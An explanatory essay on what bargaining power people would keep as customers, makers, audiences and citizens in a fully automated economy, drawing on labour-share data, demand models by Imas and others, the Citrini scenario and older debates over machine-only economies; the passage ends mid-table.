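# What people would still be needed for in a fully automated economy: customers, makers, audiences and citizens

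## How being needed has protected people, and what full automation would leave

Most adults in modern economies live on what they earn by working. Their work also gives them some leverage over employers and governments, which would lose something if the work stopped. AI researchers and economists have begun to ask what would happen to that leverage if machines could do all productive work more cheaply than people, and why anyone with power would still take account of people whose work nobody needed.

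The question is clearest in a fully automated economy, where machines can do every task more cheaply than people, except where having a person do it is part of what the buyer wants (a concert by a human pianist, say). Automation had gone part of the way there by late 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, the best AI agent delivered work that a paying client would accept for 16.1% of projects by July 2026, up from 2.5% in October 2025, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

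Economists track the position of workers through the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, land and firms. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, calls the labour share a barometer of who has the upper hand. Leverage is the ability to win concessions because a powerful party would lose something if you withheld what you provide, and a strike is the clearest use of it. The labour share measures leverage only roughly, because workers can have leverage they never use, and their share of income can fall while their pay rises if income from capital rises faster.

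Leverage is different from usefulness, and both are different from moral worth. A newborn baby has full moral worth but does no useful work. In a village with far more labourers than the land can employ, a labourer may grow the food that everyone eats and still have to accept whatever wage the landowner offers, because ten others would take the job. Full automation would therefore not reduce anyone's moral worth, and people would not regain power merely because somebody still had a use for them.

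### The argument from dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because all of them needed people to function. People exert some of their influence deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. They have the rest because farms, factories and ministries stop when people stop turning up. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it.

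Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly pursuing their own interests, help produce and deliver it. She has the money mainly because she does useful work herself. If AI takes over the work, money by default stops going mainly to workers, and people lose their place both as producers and as customers.

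In this argument, competition is enough to displace people, without a coup or malicious AI. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions falls behind competitors that use faster, cheaper AI, so even firms that would prefer to keep people are under pressure to replace them. Unions lose leverage once employers have an alternative to their members. Socially harmful industries can use competent AI even if people would rather not work in them. These pressures compound because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to use the state to protect their economic position.

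Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and the labour share at around 60%, and they describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. Those figures support their picture of an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people. The labour share looks less stable now. In the series Phillips charts, which covers businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. It reached a record low the next quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, and reports that the year was on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less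 than half.

These figures show that the labour share can move a long way within one working lifetime, but they don't show that the dependence argument is coming true. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, long before AI could do much office work. A labour share of about half also means that employers still depend heavily on people.

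The historical half of the argument is harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues concede that societies which relied on human work have also seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim that such societies still left people some influence, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Slavery is a difficult case for them, because slaveholders depended heavily on the work of enslaved people and this dependence gave them a reason to use force. Being needed seems to protect people only when they can also refuse to work. Pensioners are difficult for the opposite reason, since they do little paid work and many rich countries treat them well. But pensioners vote, own property and have working relatives, so their treatment is weak evidence of what would happen to a whole population no longer useful as workers.

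Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stalls, people keep the leverage they have as workers. The possibility of a stall is a reason to doubt that full automation will arrive on any particular schedule, but it leaves open what people would have to bargain with if full automation did arrive.

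Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps much better off than today, through owning capital or receiving government payments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. GDP grows quickly, while a growing share of economic activity serves AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure. This outcome would be easy to miss because the usual measures of prosperity would all look good. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as total output rises. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which would make necessities unaffordable.

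### When machines can replace workers, and when workers become redundant

How far people would fall depends in part on wages, and here the economics allows a finer distinction. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, separate the claim that machines can replace labour from the claim that labour is redundant. They write the first as a condition on production. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output that an economy gets from an amount of labour ℓ and an amount of machines m. Machines can replace labour if, for any ℓ above zero and any m, there is some extra quantity of machines Δm such that

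F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

The condition is that enough extra machines can always make up for the loss of every worker. It doesn't include prices, so even when it holds, firms will go on hiring people if the extra machines cost many times what the workers do.

Korinek and Juelfs call labour redundant when the machines that substitute for it cost less than keeping a person alive. In a competitive market, nobody will pay a worker more for a job than a machine would cost to do it, so wages have a ceiling that falls as machines improve. For centuries, workers have responded by moving to jobs that were harder to automate and paid better. Once machines can do every job, workers can no longer do this, and if the ceiling drops below subsistence, people can no longer live on wages alone.

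Korinek and Juelfs quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared human workers to farm horses. Tractors first reduced the need for horses and then ended it, and Leontief expected humans to lose their role as the most important factor of production in much the same way. The comparison fits people only as workers, since people, unlike horses, also own property, buy things and vote.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains why labour has earned so much more than subsistence until now. Labour was the bottleneck in the industrial economy because factories and machines could multiply, but each needed people to run it, and average returns to labour rose to about 20 times what people need to subsist. The paper then models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, together with robots for the physical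 work. Output becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital, L is labour and M is AI and robots. Because L and M are added together, one more worker raises output by exactly as much as one more unit of M. When M is easy to expand, labour loses the scarcity that made it valuable.

Some economists doubt that full automation would make workers redundant. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AGI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, making labour "replicable". Restrepo finds that wages stay positive and on average exceed their level before AGI. Computing power is finite and has other uses, so hiring a person frees the computing power that would have done the job. In a competitive market, the wage settles at the value of what that computing power could produce elsewhere.

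Restrepo's disagreement with Korinek and Juelfs depends on how cheap it can become to replicate human work. Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed for each kind of work eventually settles at some level above zero, which stops wages from falling below a certain point, while Korinek and Juelfs allow the cost to keep falling until it is less than a person needs to subsist. Restrepo's model also leaves out land, so it does not cover the case in which machines outbid people for the means of staying alive. Neither assumption about cost is obviously right, but it matters that high wages and full automation can coexist in theory.

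Steady wages do not bring influence, though. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income tends to zero even as wages hold up, because wages are tied to the cost of replicating a fixed population's work while output grows with the stock of computing power. He calculates that labour's share can be no larger than human brains' share of all computing power, human and machine. At the top of the range he uses, 10^18 operations per second per brain, eight billion people have roughly 10^28. He cites an estimate that machines could reach 10^54 in the long run, which would leave labour with at most about one part in 10^26 of income. His figure for machines at present is 10^21, far below the human total, so the calculation applies to a distant limit and not to the next few decades. But the model points towards relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have almost no economic influence.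 If people became redundant and had no transfers or property, their disempowerment would be absolute.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will be missed. In its model, the bottleneck is checking. If firms deploy AI work faster than people can verify it, the economy fills up with output that only looks valuable. People would keep an essential role in setting goals, verifying results and carrying liability. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for this. When its developers tried replacing their human judges with automated ones, the automated judges overstated the success rate of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold, as 新智元 reported. That result concerns the AI judges of mid-2026 and does not suggest that verification will resist automation for good. If it did resist, the economy would not be fully automated, and the people who did the checking would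 have the familiar leverage that comes from being needed.

### The limit on concessions

The wage ceiling is one case of a general rule. A powerful party will give up no more for what people provide than it would lose by doing without it or have to give up for the best substitute, whichever is smaller. This limit on concessions applies to votes and applause as much as to labour.

Suppose a hospital would lose $300 a day if nobody did a technician's job, and a machine can do the job for $120 a day. The hospital will pay the technician at most $120. If the machine's price drops to $15 a day while food and shelter cost $25, the technician is redundant in Korinek and Juelfs's sense, although the work is still worth $300 a day to the hospital. Now suppose that no machine can do the job, but the hospital would lose only $10 a day by leaving it undone. The hospital will then pay at most $10, too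 little to live on, even though the technician is irreplaceable.

People may get much less than the limit. The best substitute for a technician is usually another technician, so one person can have little bargaining power even where technicians would have a lot if they bargained together.

In Restrepo's model, the work that people keep might be quite limited. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, from supplementary work, for which he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, and machines eventually take part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but society would not treat a shortage of it as a crisis, and its pay stays below what automating it would cost. He also assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch, and asks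 whether a parent would really keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. The assumption is plausible for medicine but much less so where the buyer wants a person, as at the piano recital, where a substitute might cost a great deal.

Full automation would leave people at least four roles in which somebody might still lose something by ignoring them. As customers, they have spending that firms selling to households want, although the money would have to come from somewhere other than wages. As makers, some produce things that buyers value because a person made them. People are also audiences and rivals for one another, because status depends on others noticing it, and a positional good, such as the best house in town, is worth having partly because other people do not have it. As citizens, they can grant or refuse a government legitimacy, which is the belief,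 among the ruled and those who enforce the rules, that it has the right to rule. An AI agent could substitute for people in each role by spending money, passing its work off as a person's, applauding, or enforcing a ruler's orders whether or not they are rightful. The cheaper and more convincing the substitute, the lower the limit on what people can ask for in return.

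## Whether firms need customers who earn wages

A company that replaces its workers with machines still has to sell what the machines make, and most of its customers live on wages from other companies. So it can seem that owners would lose revenue if they let the public become poor. If that is right, people would keep some leverage after their work lost its value.

The best-known version of the argument that firms need customers who earn wages is a story about Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union. In the popular telling, Henry Ford II showed Reuther round an automated factory in the 1960s and asked how he would get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asked how Ford would get them to buy cars. Lighter (2014), in *Quote in the News*, reproduces the findings of Garson O'Toole, of the website Quote Investigator. Reuther did tell the story, but he set it in the early 1950s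 and described the other man only as a company official. The earliest evidence O'Toole found comes from a union conference on automation in November 1954.

The writer Martin Ford turned the joke into an economic argument. In a passage from his book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, quoted by Imas in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Ford predicts that automation will eventually send a mass-market economy into decline, because the people who rely on jobs for their income are the same people who buy the products. Reich (2026), a former US labour secretary, directs the argument at the heads of AI companies in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*. He writes that their companies are worth little without buyers, and that people who have lost their jobs to AI won't be able to buy much. He appeals to these leaders' self-interest, and thinks part of the answer is for them to realise how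 much they need a public with money to spend.

### Imas's island

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, starts with a parable. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. The owners supply nets and ladders. The workers do the work and spend all their wages, while each owner wants no more than ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other jobs, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. Only the owners' demand for 200 units a day remains, although the machines could produce 10,000.

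The island's economy has shrunk, but its owners eat exactly what they ate before. They have lost only sales whose proceeds they had no use for. So even if demand collapses completely, it isn't obvious that owners would give anything up to get their customers back.

Imas then turns the parable into a model. Firms produce only what they can sell and leave the rest of their machines idle, so spending determines output. Some spending is a baseline that people buy whatever their income, and the rest depends on income. Workers and owners differ in their marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. Imas sets it at 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. If s is the labour share, the average for the whole economy is

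c = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s).

Every dollar that one person spends is another person's income, and that person spends a fraction c of it, and so on. Adding up the rounds gives

output = baseline consumption / (1 − c).

Before automation, the labour share is 0.60, which makes c 0.62. The baseline is 38, so output is 38/0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05, which lowers c to 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but the baseline rises only to 40 because people have a limited appetite for more of the same goods. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy can produce far more than before.

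The same formula shows what would prevent the fall. The table's row for a 5% labour share is Imas's example, and the other rows apply his formula to other labour shares.

| Labour share | c | Output if the baseline is 40 | Baseline needed to keep output at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.62 | 105 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 68 | 59 |
| 5% | 0.235 | 52 | 76.5 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 50 | 80 |

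Even with no wages, output would hold up if baseline consumption rose from 38 to 80, a little more than double, which isn't an outlandish increase. But people without wages can only buy things with savings, dividends or benefits, so either owners would have to buy much more or someone would have to give everyone else money. The formula gives the same output in both cases, but ordinary people would have less leverage in the first, because firms wouldn't need them as customers.

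The results also depend heavily on how little the baseline grows. If it rises only to 40, output starts to fall once the labour share drops below about 57%. On some measures the US labour share has fallen since 1960, yet the economy has grown several times over, so people evidently found a lot more to buy.

### What the collapse depends on

The harshest assumption in this version of the model is that whatever owners save drops out of the economy. Normally, a bank or bond market passes savings on to someone who invests them. If people save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates fall until more projects become worthwhile. Imas therefore adds investment to the model, along with a floor under interest rates. The floor exists because savers can hold cash, which makes it hard for a central bank to push rates far below zero.

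In this second version, investment starts at 15% of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50% of output to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37. This is lower than in the first version because firms that expect weak sales also stop building.

Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy, and he wrote the model down partly to find out how much would have to go wrong for that to happen. Owners would have to run out of things they want. There is some precedent for this in single products. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wants 40,000 times as much light at home. People who had enough light went on to buy air conditioning, foreign holidays and video games, however, and Imas suggests that AI could bring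 new things for the rich to want, such as treatments that extend life. The change would also have to come quickly, without governments expanding social insurance or responding in any other way.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas reduces the conditions to two. Owners' wants must have a hard limit, and the money they don't spend must not go into investment. Imas recalls that Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, read the essay and objected that these conditions were very implausible, and that he told Trammell this was the essay's point. Patel finds the second condition especially strange, because he thinks it would be crazy for nobody to want more data centres in a world where AI can do any job.

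Patel's objection is hard to answer, at least for the long run. Some of the richest people alive show no sign of wanting to stop accumulating wealth. Patel cites Mark Zuckerberg, who could take dividends from his stake in Meta and spend them but prefers to let the company build. Trammell adds that if some people never tire of accumulating capital, they will save more than others and end up with most of the wealth.

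These replies give reasons to think a collapse is unlikely, but they do little to support the popular argument that firms need customers who earn wages. If owners keep output high by buying life extension or building data centres, firms have plenty of demand without ordinary households. Wage-earners would have leverage through their spending only if nothing else could replace it, so the less likely a collapse is, the less owners have to fear from losing them as customers.

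### Saving too little, and automating too much

Until recently, economists studying AI gave little attention to demand. When Gries and Naudé built a growth model of AI that allowed for weak demand, in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (2018), they found virtually no others. Two other models show how automation could shrink an economy, and they differ from Imas's model in who loses.

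In "Robots Are Us", by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two co-authors, the problem is that people save too little. Young people work and save, old people live off their savings, and those savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings. Some of the young can choose between writing code and producing "prayers", the paper's name for personal services that machines can't provide. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff describes what happens when code starts to last longer. At first coders' work is worth more, so wages rise, the young save more and the economy booms. But as old code accumulates, new coders have to compete with programs written by people who have since died. Many go back to producing prayers, which lowers wages there too. The young then save less, and the stock of capital shrinks.

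In a simulation that Imas reports, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. Wages end up 25% lower and the capital stock 65% lower. If people save at a much higher rate, however, the same technology leaves them permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a long time to respond.

This route gives owners even less reason to make concessions, because the generation that holds the capital when the technology improves gains from it. The people who lose come later, many of them not yet born, and they have nothing to bargain with.

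Fornaro and Wolf (2026) also study weak demand in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, but owners in their model never reach a hard limit on what they want. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners enjoy holding wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so weak demand can put people out of work. AI then increases the share of tasks that machines can do, and each firm automates to cut its costs without considering that the workers it replaces are other firms' customers. When enough firms automate, even those firms can lose sales, a result Fornaro and Wolf call a paradox of productivity.

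If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output in this model falls in exact proportion to the rise in the capital share. In the model's numerical example, the capital share rises from 40% to 43% and output falls from 100 to about 93, even though full employment would have raised it to 110.

The split between workers and owners matters more for leverage than the total does. Workers start with 60 and owners with 40. In the slump, workers get about 53 and owners as a group still get 40, before allowing for wear on their machines. With full employment, workers would have had about 63 and owners about 47, so in this model owners would gain about 7% of the original output from strong demand.

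However, they don't need to pay workers to get it. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf warn that this could be difficult, because full employment during rapid automation may at first cause inflation, and interest rates may later reach their lower limit. They also suggest subsidising employment, and stress that they are not forecasting a slump. Employment subsidies make sense while firms still have useful jobs to offer, but in a fully automated economy they would mostly be a roundabout way of giving people money.

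Full automation is far beyond the small change that Fornaro and Wolf simulate. If their formula still held there, output would fall from 100 to 40, and owners would receive all of it. As in the island example, the economy would be much smaller, but owners would be no worse off than before.

### The Citrini scenario

The popular argument reached investors in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, US unemployment stands at 10.2%, and the stock market has fallen 38% from its peak. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) asked what a shift of income from workers to owners would do to an economy in which one person's spending is another's income. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore*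 (2026) suggested that the self-published memo had helped cause that week's dip in share prices. The dip is mainly evidence of how nervous investors were.

The memo describes a loop. Companies lay off staff and spend the added profit on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies with weaker sales cut costs by buying still more AI. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households, because machines spend nothing on discretionary goods (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). The memo puts white-collar workers at half of US employment and about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so the loss of their salaries would hurt many businesses.

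Debt makes the loop worse. Citrini Research (2026) points out that mortgage lenders assume a borrower will keep earning roughly the same income, often for thirty years. In the memo's scenario, borrowers with excellent credit lose that income. They keep up their payments for a while by draining their savings and buying only necessities, so spending falls well before defaults show up in the statistics. This part of the scenario doesn't require the rich to stop wanting more of anything, which makes it more believable than the island as an account of a few bad years.

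*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the best-known reply, by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight argues that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes, and that companies spend, reinvest or distribute their profits, or pay them in tax. He says the scenario would require labour income to collapse and owners to spend none of theirs. He also expects automation to limit itself, because replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, whose price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. He notes that job postings for software engineers in early 2026 were up 11% on a year earlier.

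Flight is right to ask where the profits go, but the scenario requires less than he claims. In Imas's example, owners spend a fifth of each extra dollar, and output still halves because nobody invests the rest. Computing costs would slow automation, but not if computing became cheap enough, as it does by definition in a fully automated economy. The job postings are evidence against the memo's opening, in which layoffs begin in early 2026, but most of the damage it describes comes in 2027 and 2028.

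Lichtenberg also reports a historical parallel that some commentators thought supported Citrini. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, British output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. It does show that workers can miss out on growth for decades. But the economy grew throughout, so as evidence that growth needs well-paid customers it points the wrong way. (British manufacturers could also sell abroad, which is no help if the same thing happens everywhere at once.)

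Some readers thought the government could easily prevent the slump. In a forum discussion that shares the memo's title, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one asked why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, couldn't just create money and hand it out. Another replied that it could, but that investors should take seriously even a 5% chance that it would fail to do so. Imas told Patel that he found the memo's unemployment plausible if automation came quickly, but not its shrinking economy. He contrasted the memo's scenario with the Great Depression, when technology was not expanding what the economy could produce.

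### Customers without wages

Korinek and Juelfs call the popular argument that firms need wage-earning customers a fallacy. They agree that there must be demand for whatever an economy produces, but argue that it doesn't have to come from people, since machines could produce goods that serve only as inputs for other machines. People can also buy things without wages, using income from capital or land or government benefits, and the government can buy things itself.

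The first reply is that there could be a closed machine economy, in which firms and machines produce for one another without any human buyers. The second is that even if every economy needs human customers, their money doesn't have to come from wages. A retired couple living on dividends are as good for business as a couple with jobs.

Where their income comes from matters a great deal to the customers. Someone who owns shares or land has a claim on income whether or not anyone wants her as a customer, while someone who lives on benefits depends on whoever decides to pay them. In the interview with Patel, Imas worries that if people can no longer earn, a basic income leaves them dependent on the politicians in power. He prefers to give everyone a share of capital. His essay proposes a fund that pays dividends to all citizens, as Alaska's does from its oil wealth, with stakes that nobody can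 sell. Such a fund would keep demand up, but people would be secure because they owned part of it, not because firms needed them as customers.

Even if firms as a group needed ordinary people's spending and could get it only by paying for it, individual firms might still not pay. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2% of all household spending and makes 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It gives $1 million to people who have lost their jobs, and they spend $900,000 of it. About $18,000 of that is spent at the chain, earning it $4,500 in profit. The other $882,000 goes to landlords, car makers and rival supermarkets, which contributed nothing.

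This is the paradox of productivity again. Each firm would like the others to give the public money to spend, just as each would like the others to keep their staff. Reich's hope that AI leaders will realize how much they need consumers isn't enough, because a leader who understood this would still do better by letting other firms pay. A government could solve the problem by taxing all firms at once. But firms that sell mainly to the rich, or to other firms, would get little back from the tax and have good reason to lobby against it.

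Giving people money to spend doesn't make owners as a group richer when the economy is running at full capacity, even if the money comes from a tax on everyone. Suppose a shopkeeper gives a man $100, and he spends it in her shop. She has her $100 back but no longer has the goods, so she is worse off. Likewise, whatever owners give people to spend comes back to them as revenue, but in exchange they hand over goods, energy and machine time that they could have used themselves. They might still do this out of decency or fear of unrest.

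Idle capacity makes it less costly to pay people to spend, because machines that would otherwise stand still can supply the extra goods at little cost. Owners can still lose money by doing so. In Imas's first model with a labour share of zero, all income from production goes to owners. Suppose the government taxes owners $1 and gives it to people who spend 90 cents of it, while owners cut their own spending by 20 cents. Total spending rises by 70 cents at first and by 87.5 cents once later rounds of spending are included. Owners have therefore paid a dollar and received 87.5 cents back. They would have broken even if the recipients had spent the whole dollar.

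Owners come out ahead only if something else changes too. They might invest idle savings once their machines are busier, or the government could create or borrow the dollar instead of taxing it from them. If the government did that, the same 90 cents of spending would raise owners' income by about $1.13, although any later tax to repay a loan would take some of that back. Owners in a deep slump could therefore have a selfish reason to support payments to the public, at least until the idle machines were busy again. But the government could also get the machines running by spending the money it creates or borrows on power stations or data centres, which would not require ordinary customers.

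## Whether machines could be the customers

Power stations and data centres also need buyers for what they produce. In a closed machine economy, those buyers would be other firms and machines, and people would lose whatever leverage their spending gave them. In the early 1900s, when every machine still needed someone to tend it, economists were already arguing about whether such an economy could keep growing.

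### Machines that make machines

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, claimed that as long as the branches of industry expand in the right proportions, they provide a market for one another, however little people consume. He based this on Karl Marx's tables, which divide the economy into a department that makes means of production, such as machines and coal, and one that makes consumer goods, and show what each must buy from the other for both to grow. Most Marxists rejected his conclusion. He made the claim in a study of English trade crises (1894, in German 1901) and took it furthest in *Theoretische Grundlagen des Marxismus* (1905), where he imagines that machines have replaced every worker except one. That worker runs all the machinery, making new machines and whatever the capitalists consume, and capital goes on growing undisturbed.

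Rosa Luxemburg attacked him in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). In an economy made up only of capitalists and workers, she argued, nobody can buy the part of output that capitalists mean to turn into new capital. Workers can spend only their wages, and if capitalists consume the rest, the economy doesn't grow. Selling machines to the makers of consumer goods doesn't solve the problem, because those makers then need buyers for a larger output. She thought it absurd that capitalists would produce for one another in an endless spiral. She concluded that capitalism needed outside customers, such as peasants and colonies, and would break down once it had absorbed them all. In a reply to her critics, written in prison in 1915, she asked how the total amount of money could grow if it only moved from one pocket to another.

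Nikolai Bukharin answered Luxemburg that investment is itself demand. A capitalist who expands a factory buys machines and hires workers, and accumulating capital means adding productive capacity, which doesn't require a growing pile of cash. Her question about money also has an answer, since banks create money when they lend. Luxemburg may have been right that production for its own sake is absurd, but that doesn't make it impossible. Michał Kalecki, a later Polish economist, thought both Luxemburg's and Tugan-Baranovsky's theories were mistaken. He objected to Tugan-Baranovsky's because nothing obliges capitalists to invest as much as it requires. That objection still has force, and the collapse in Imas's model happens because owners neither spend their money nor invest it.

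If owners do invest, simple arithmetic is enough to show that growth needs no consumption. Suppose that an economy's machines can produce new machines worth half the existing stock each year, while a tenth of the stock wears out. If K is the stock and people consume nothing, then

K next year = K + 0.5K − 0.1K = 1.4K.

The stock grows by 40% a year, so it is about 29 times as large after ten years. If people consume a share c of output and owners reinvest the rest, the growth rate is 0.5(1 − c) − 0.1.

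| Share of output that people consume | Growth per year | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 29 times |
| 20% | 30% | 14 times |
| 50% | 15% | 4 times |
| 80% | 0% | unchanged |

In this economy, consumption slows growth. A firm can profit even if nobody takes anything out of it. If it starts the year with machines worth $100 million and ends it with machines worth $140 million, it has made $40 million. Its owners hold that profit as machines, which suits anyone who would rather have a bigger business than more cash.

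Growth at 40% a year couldn't last. After 50 years the stock would be about 20 million times its original size, and land, ore or energy would have run short long before that. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* describes a similar limit in the economy before industrialisation. Output was Y = A F(T, L), where T is a fixed amount of land and L is labour. Population grew until an extra person produced only enough to keep one person alive.

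Machines that multiplied freely could replace L in that formula. Owners would add machines until an extra one earned only enough to cover its upkeep, and the remaining income would go to whoever owned the land and energy. People who owned some land or energy could do very well, but machines could outbid everyone else for both. Growth would slow, but firms still wouldn't need human customers.

### AI agents as economic actors

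Korinek updated the old argument in a working paper, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), which describes people and AI agents in the same terms. Both absorb scarce resources, supply whatever they have to offer, behave in some definable way and change in number over time. A person's lunch and a server's electricity both count as absorption, so the framework doesn't treat one as the purpose of the economy and the other as a cost. Korinek then considers an economy with no people, in which AI agents both produce and absorb large quantities of output. He takes this to refute the belief that economic activity needs human demand.

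An AI agent doesn't have to enjoy anything to be a customer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, compares an agent's need for computing power to a person's need for food. Any agent with a goal needs resources to pursue it and will usually benefit from getting more, whether or not it "wants" anything in a deeper sense. A seller of computing power can do business with such an agent much as it would with a human customer.

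*The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, and that someone else has to set their goals. This is a good reason to doubt that today's software will spontaneously become a class of consumers. But a goal can outlast the person who set it. Someone could tell an agent to make a fund grow as fast as possible and then die, lose interest or lose access to the agent. Charitable endowments already operate under the instructions of dead donors, although living trustees carry them out.

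### The steel firm and the robot firm

In "Ascended Economy?" (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined where this might lead. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to drive her child to sports practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, raising profits each time.

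In the next stage, banks that lend only in order to grow replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between factories. If this happens everywhere, algorithms lend to other algorithms, which make goods for still more algorithms. The economy builds mines, railways and factories at great speed without building them for anyone.

Two firms would be enough to form such a loop. A steel firm buys mining robots, digs up iron ore with them and makes steel. A robot firm buys the steel and makes more mining robots, which it sells to the steel firm. Both firms report rising sales, and GDP goes up, although no person uses the steel or the robots.

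Alexander then argues against his own scenario. Every firm sells to somebody, and the chain of sales should eventually lead to a person buying something. Where the sales lead only to other firms, the chain of ownership should still lead to human shareholders, who expect the firm to pay them money they can spend. If the steel firm and the robot firm traded only with each other and never paid anyone, nobody would have a reason to own them. So human wants would steer the economy even if no human worked in it.

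This describes the present economy well. But long supply chains might gradually stop serving human buyers without anyone noticing, some owners might want growth for its own sake, and AI systems might become owners themselves.

Drift is easy to imagine because nobody in a supply chain sees all of it. The manager of a steel firm knows that orders are up, but often not why. Kulveit and colleagues think algorithms make only a small share of economic decisions so far, in areas such as trading and logistics, but expect firms to let AI choose more of their investments and suppliers. If every program responded only to orders and prices, a group of firms might expand for years because of one another's orders.

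Shareholders would have a remedy, though. Suppose the steel firm and the robot firm together earn $50 million a year and put all of it into expansion. Shareholders who want cash can sell, and if enough of them do, the shares become so cheap that somebody buys both firms, stops the expansion and takes the money out. The remedy can be slow, as it was around 2000, when telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. But people saving for a pension eventually want their money. Drift could therefore waste a lot of investment, but it probably wouldn't separate the economy from people permanently.

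The remedy fails if the owner, like Zuckerberg in Patel's example, would rather build than take out cash, because such an owner can let the two firms reinvest forever. Alexander's counterargument is still correct, strictly speaking, because the chain of ownership ends with a person who gets what she wants. But it doesn't reassure anyone else, since her firms don't need other people's spending.

Owners might also keep building out of fear. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional story in which robotics companies own fleets of robots that mine the materials and make the parts for more robots. As tension with governments grows, the companies build far more robots than outside customers demand, partly to protect themselves. The story is only an illustration, but the motive is familiar, since governments have long bought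 weapons that no household would want.

### Why savers end up with most of the wealth

Trammell's point is that owners who never tire of accumulating capital end up with most of the wealth. This holds even if such owners are rare at first. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return and spends the rest, so her wealth grows by 18% a year. The other reinvests half, so his grows by 10%.

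| Years | Saver's share of their joint wealth | Share of their joint income spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 23% |
| 25 | 85% | 16% |
| 50 | 97% | 11% |

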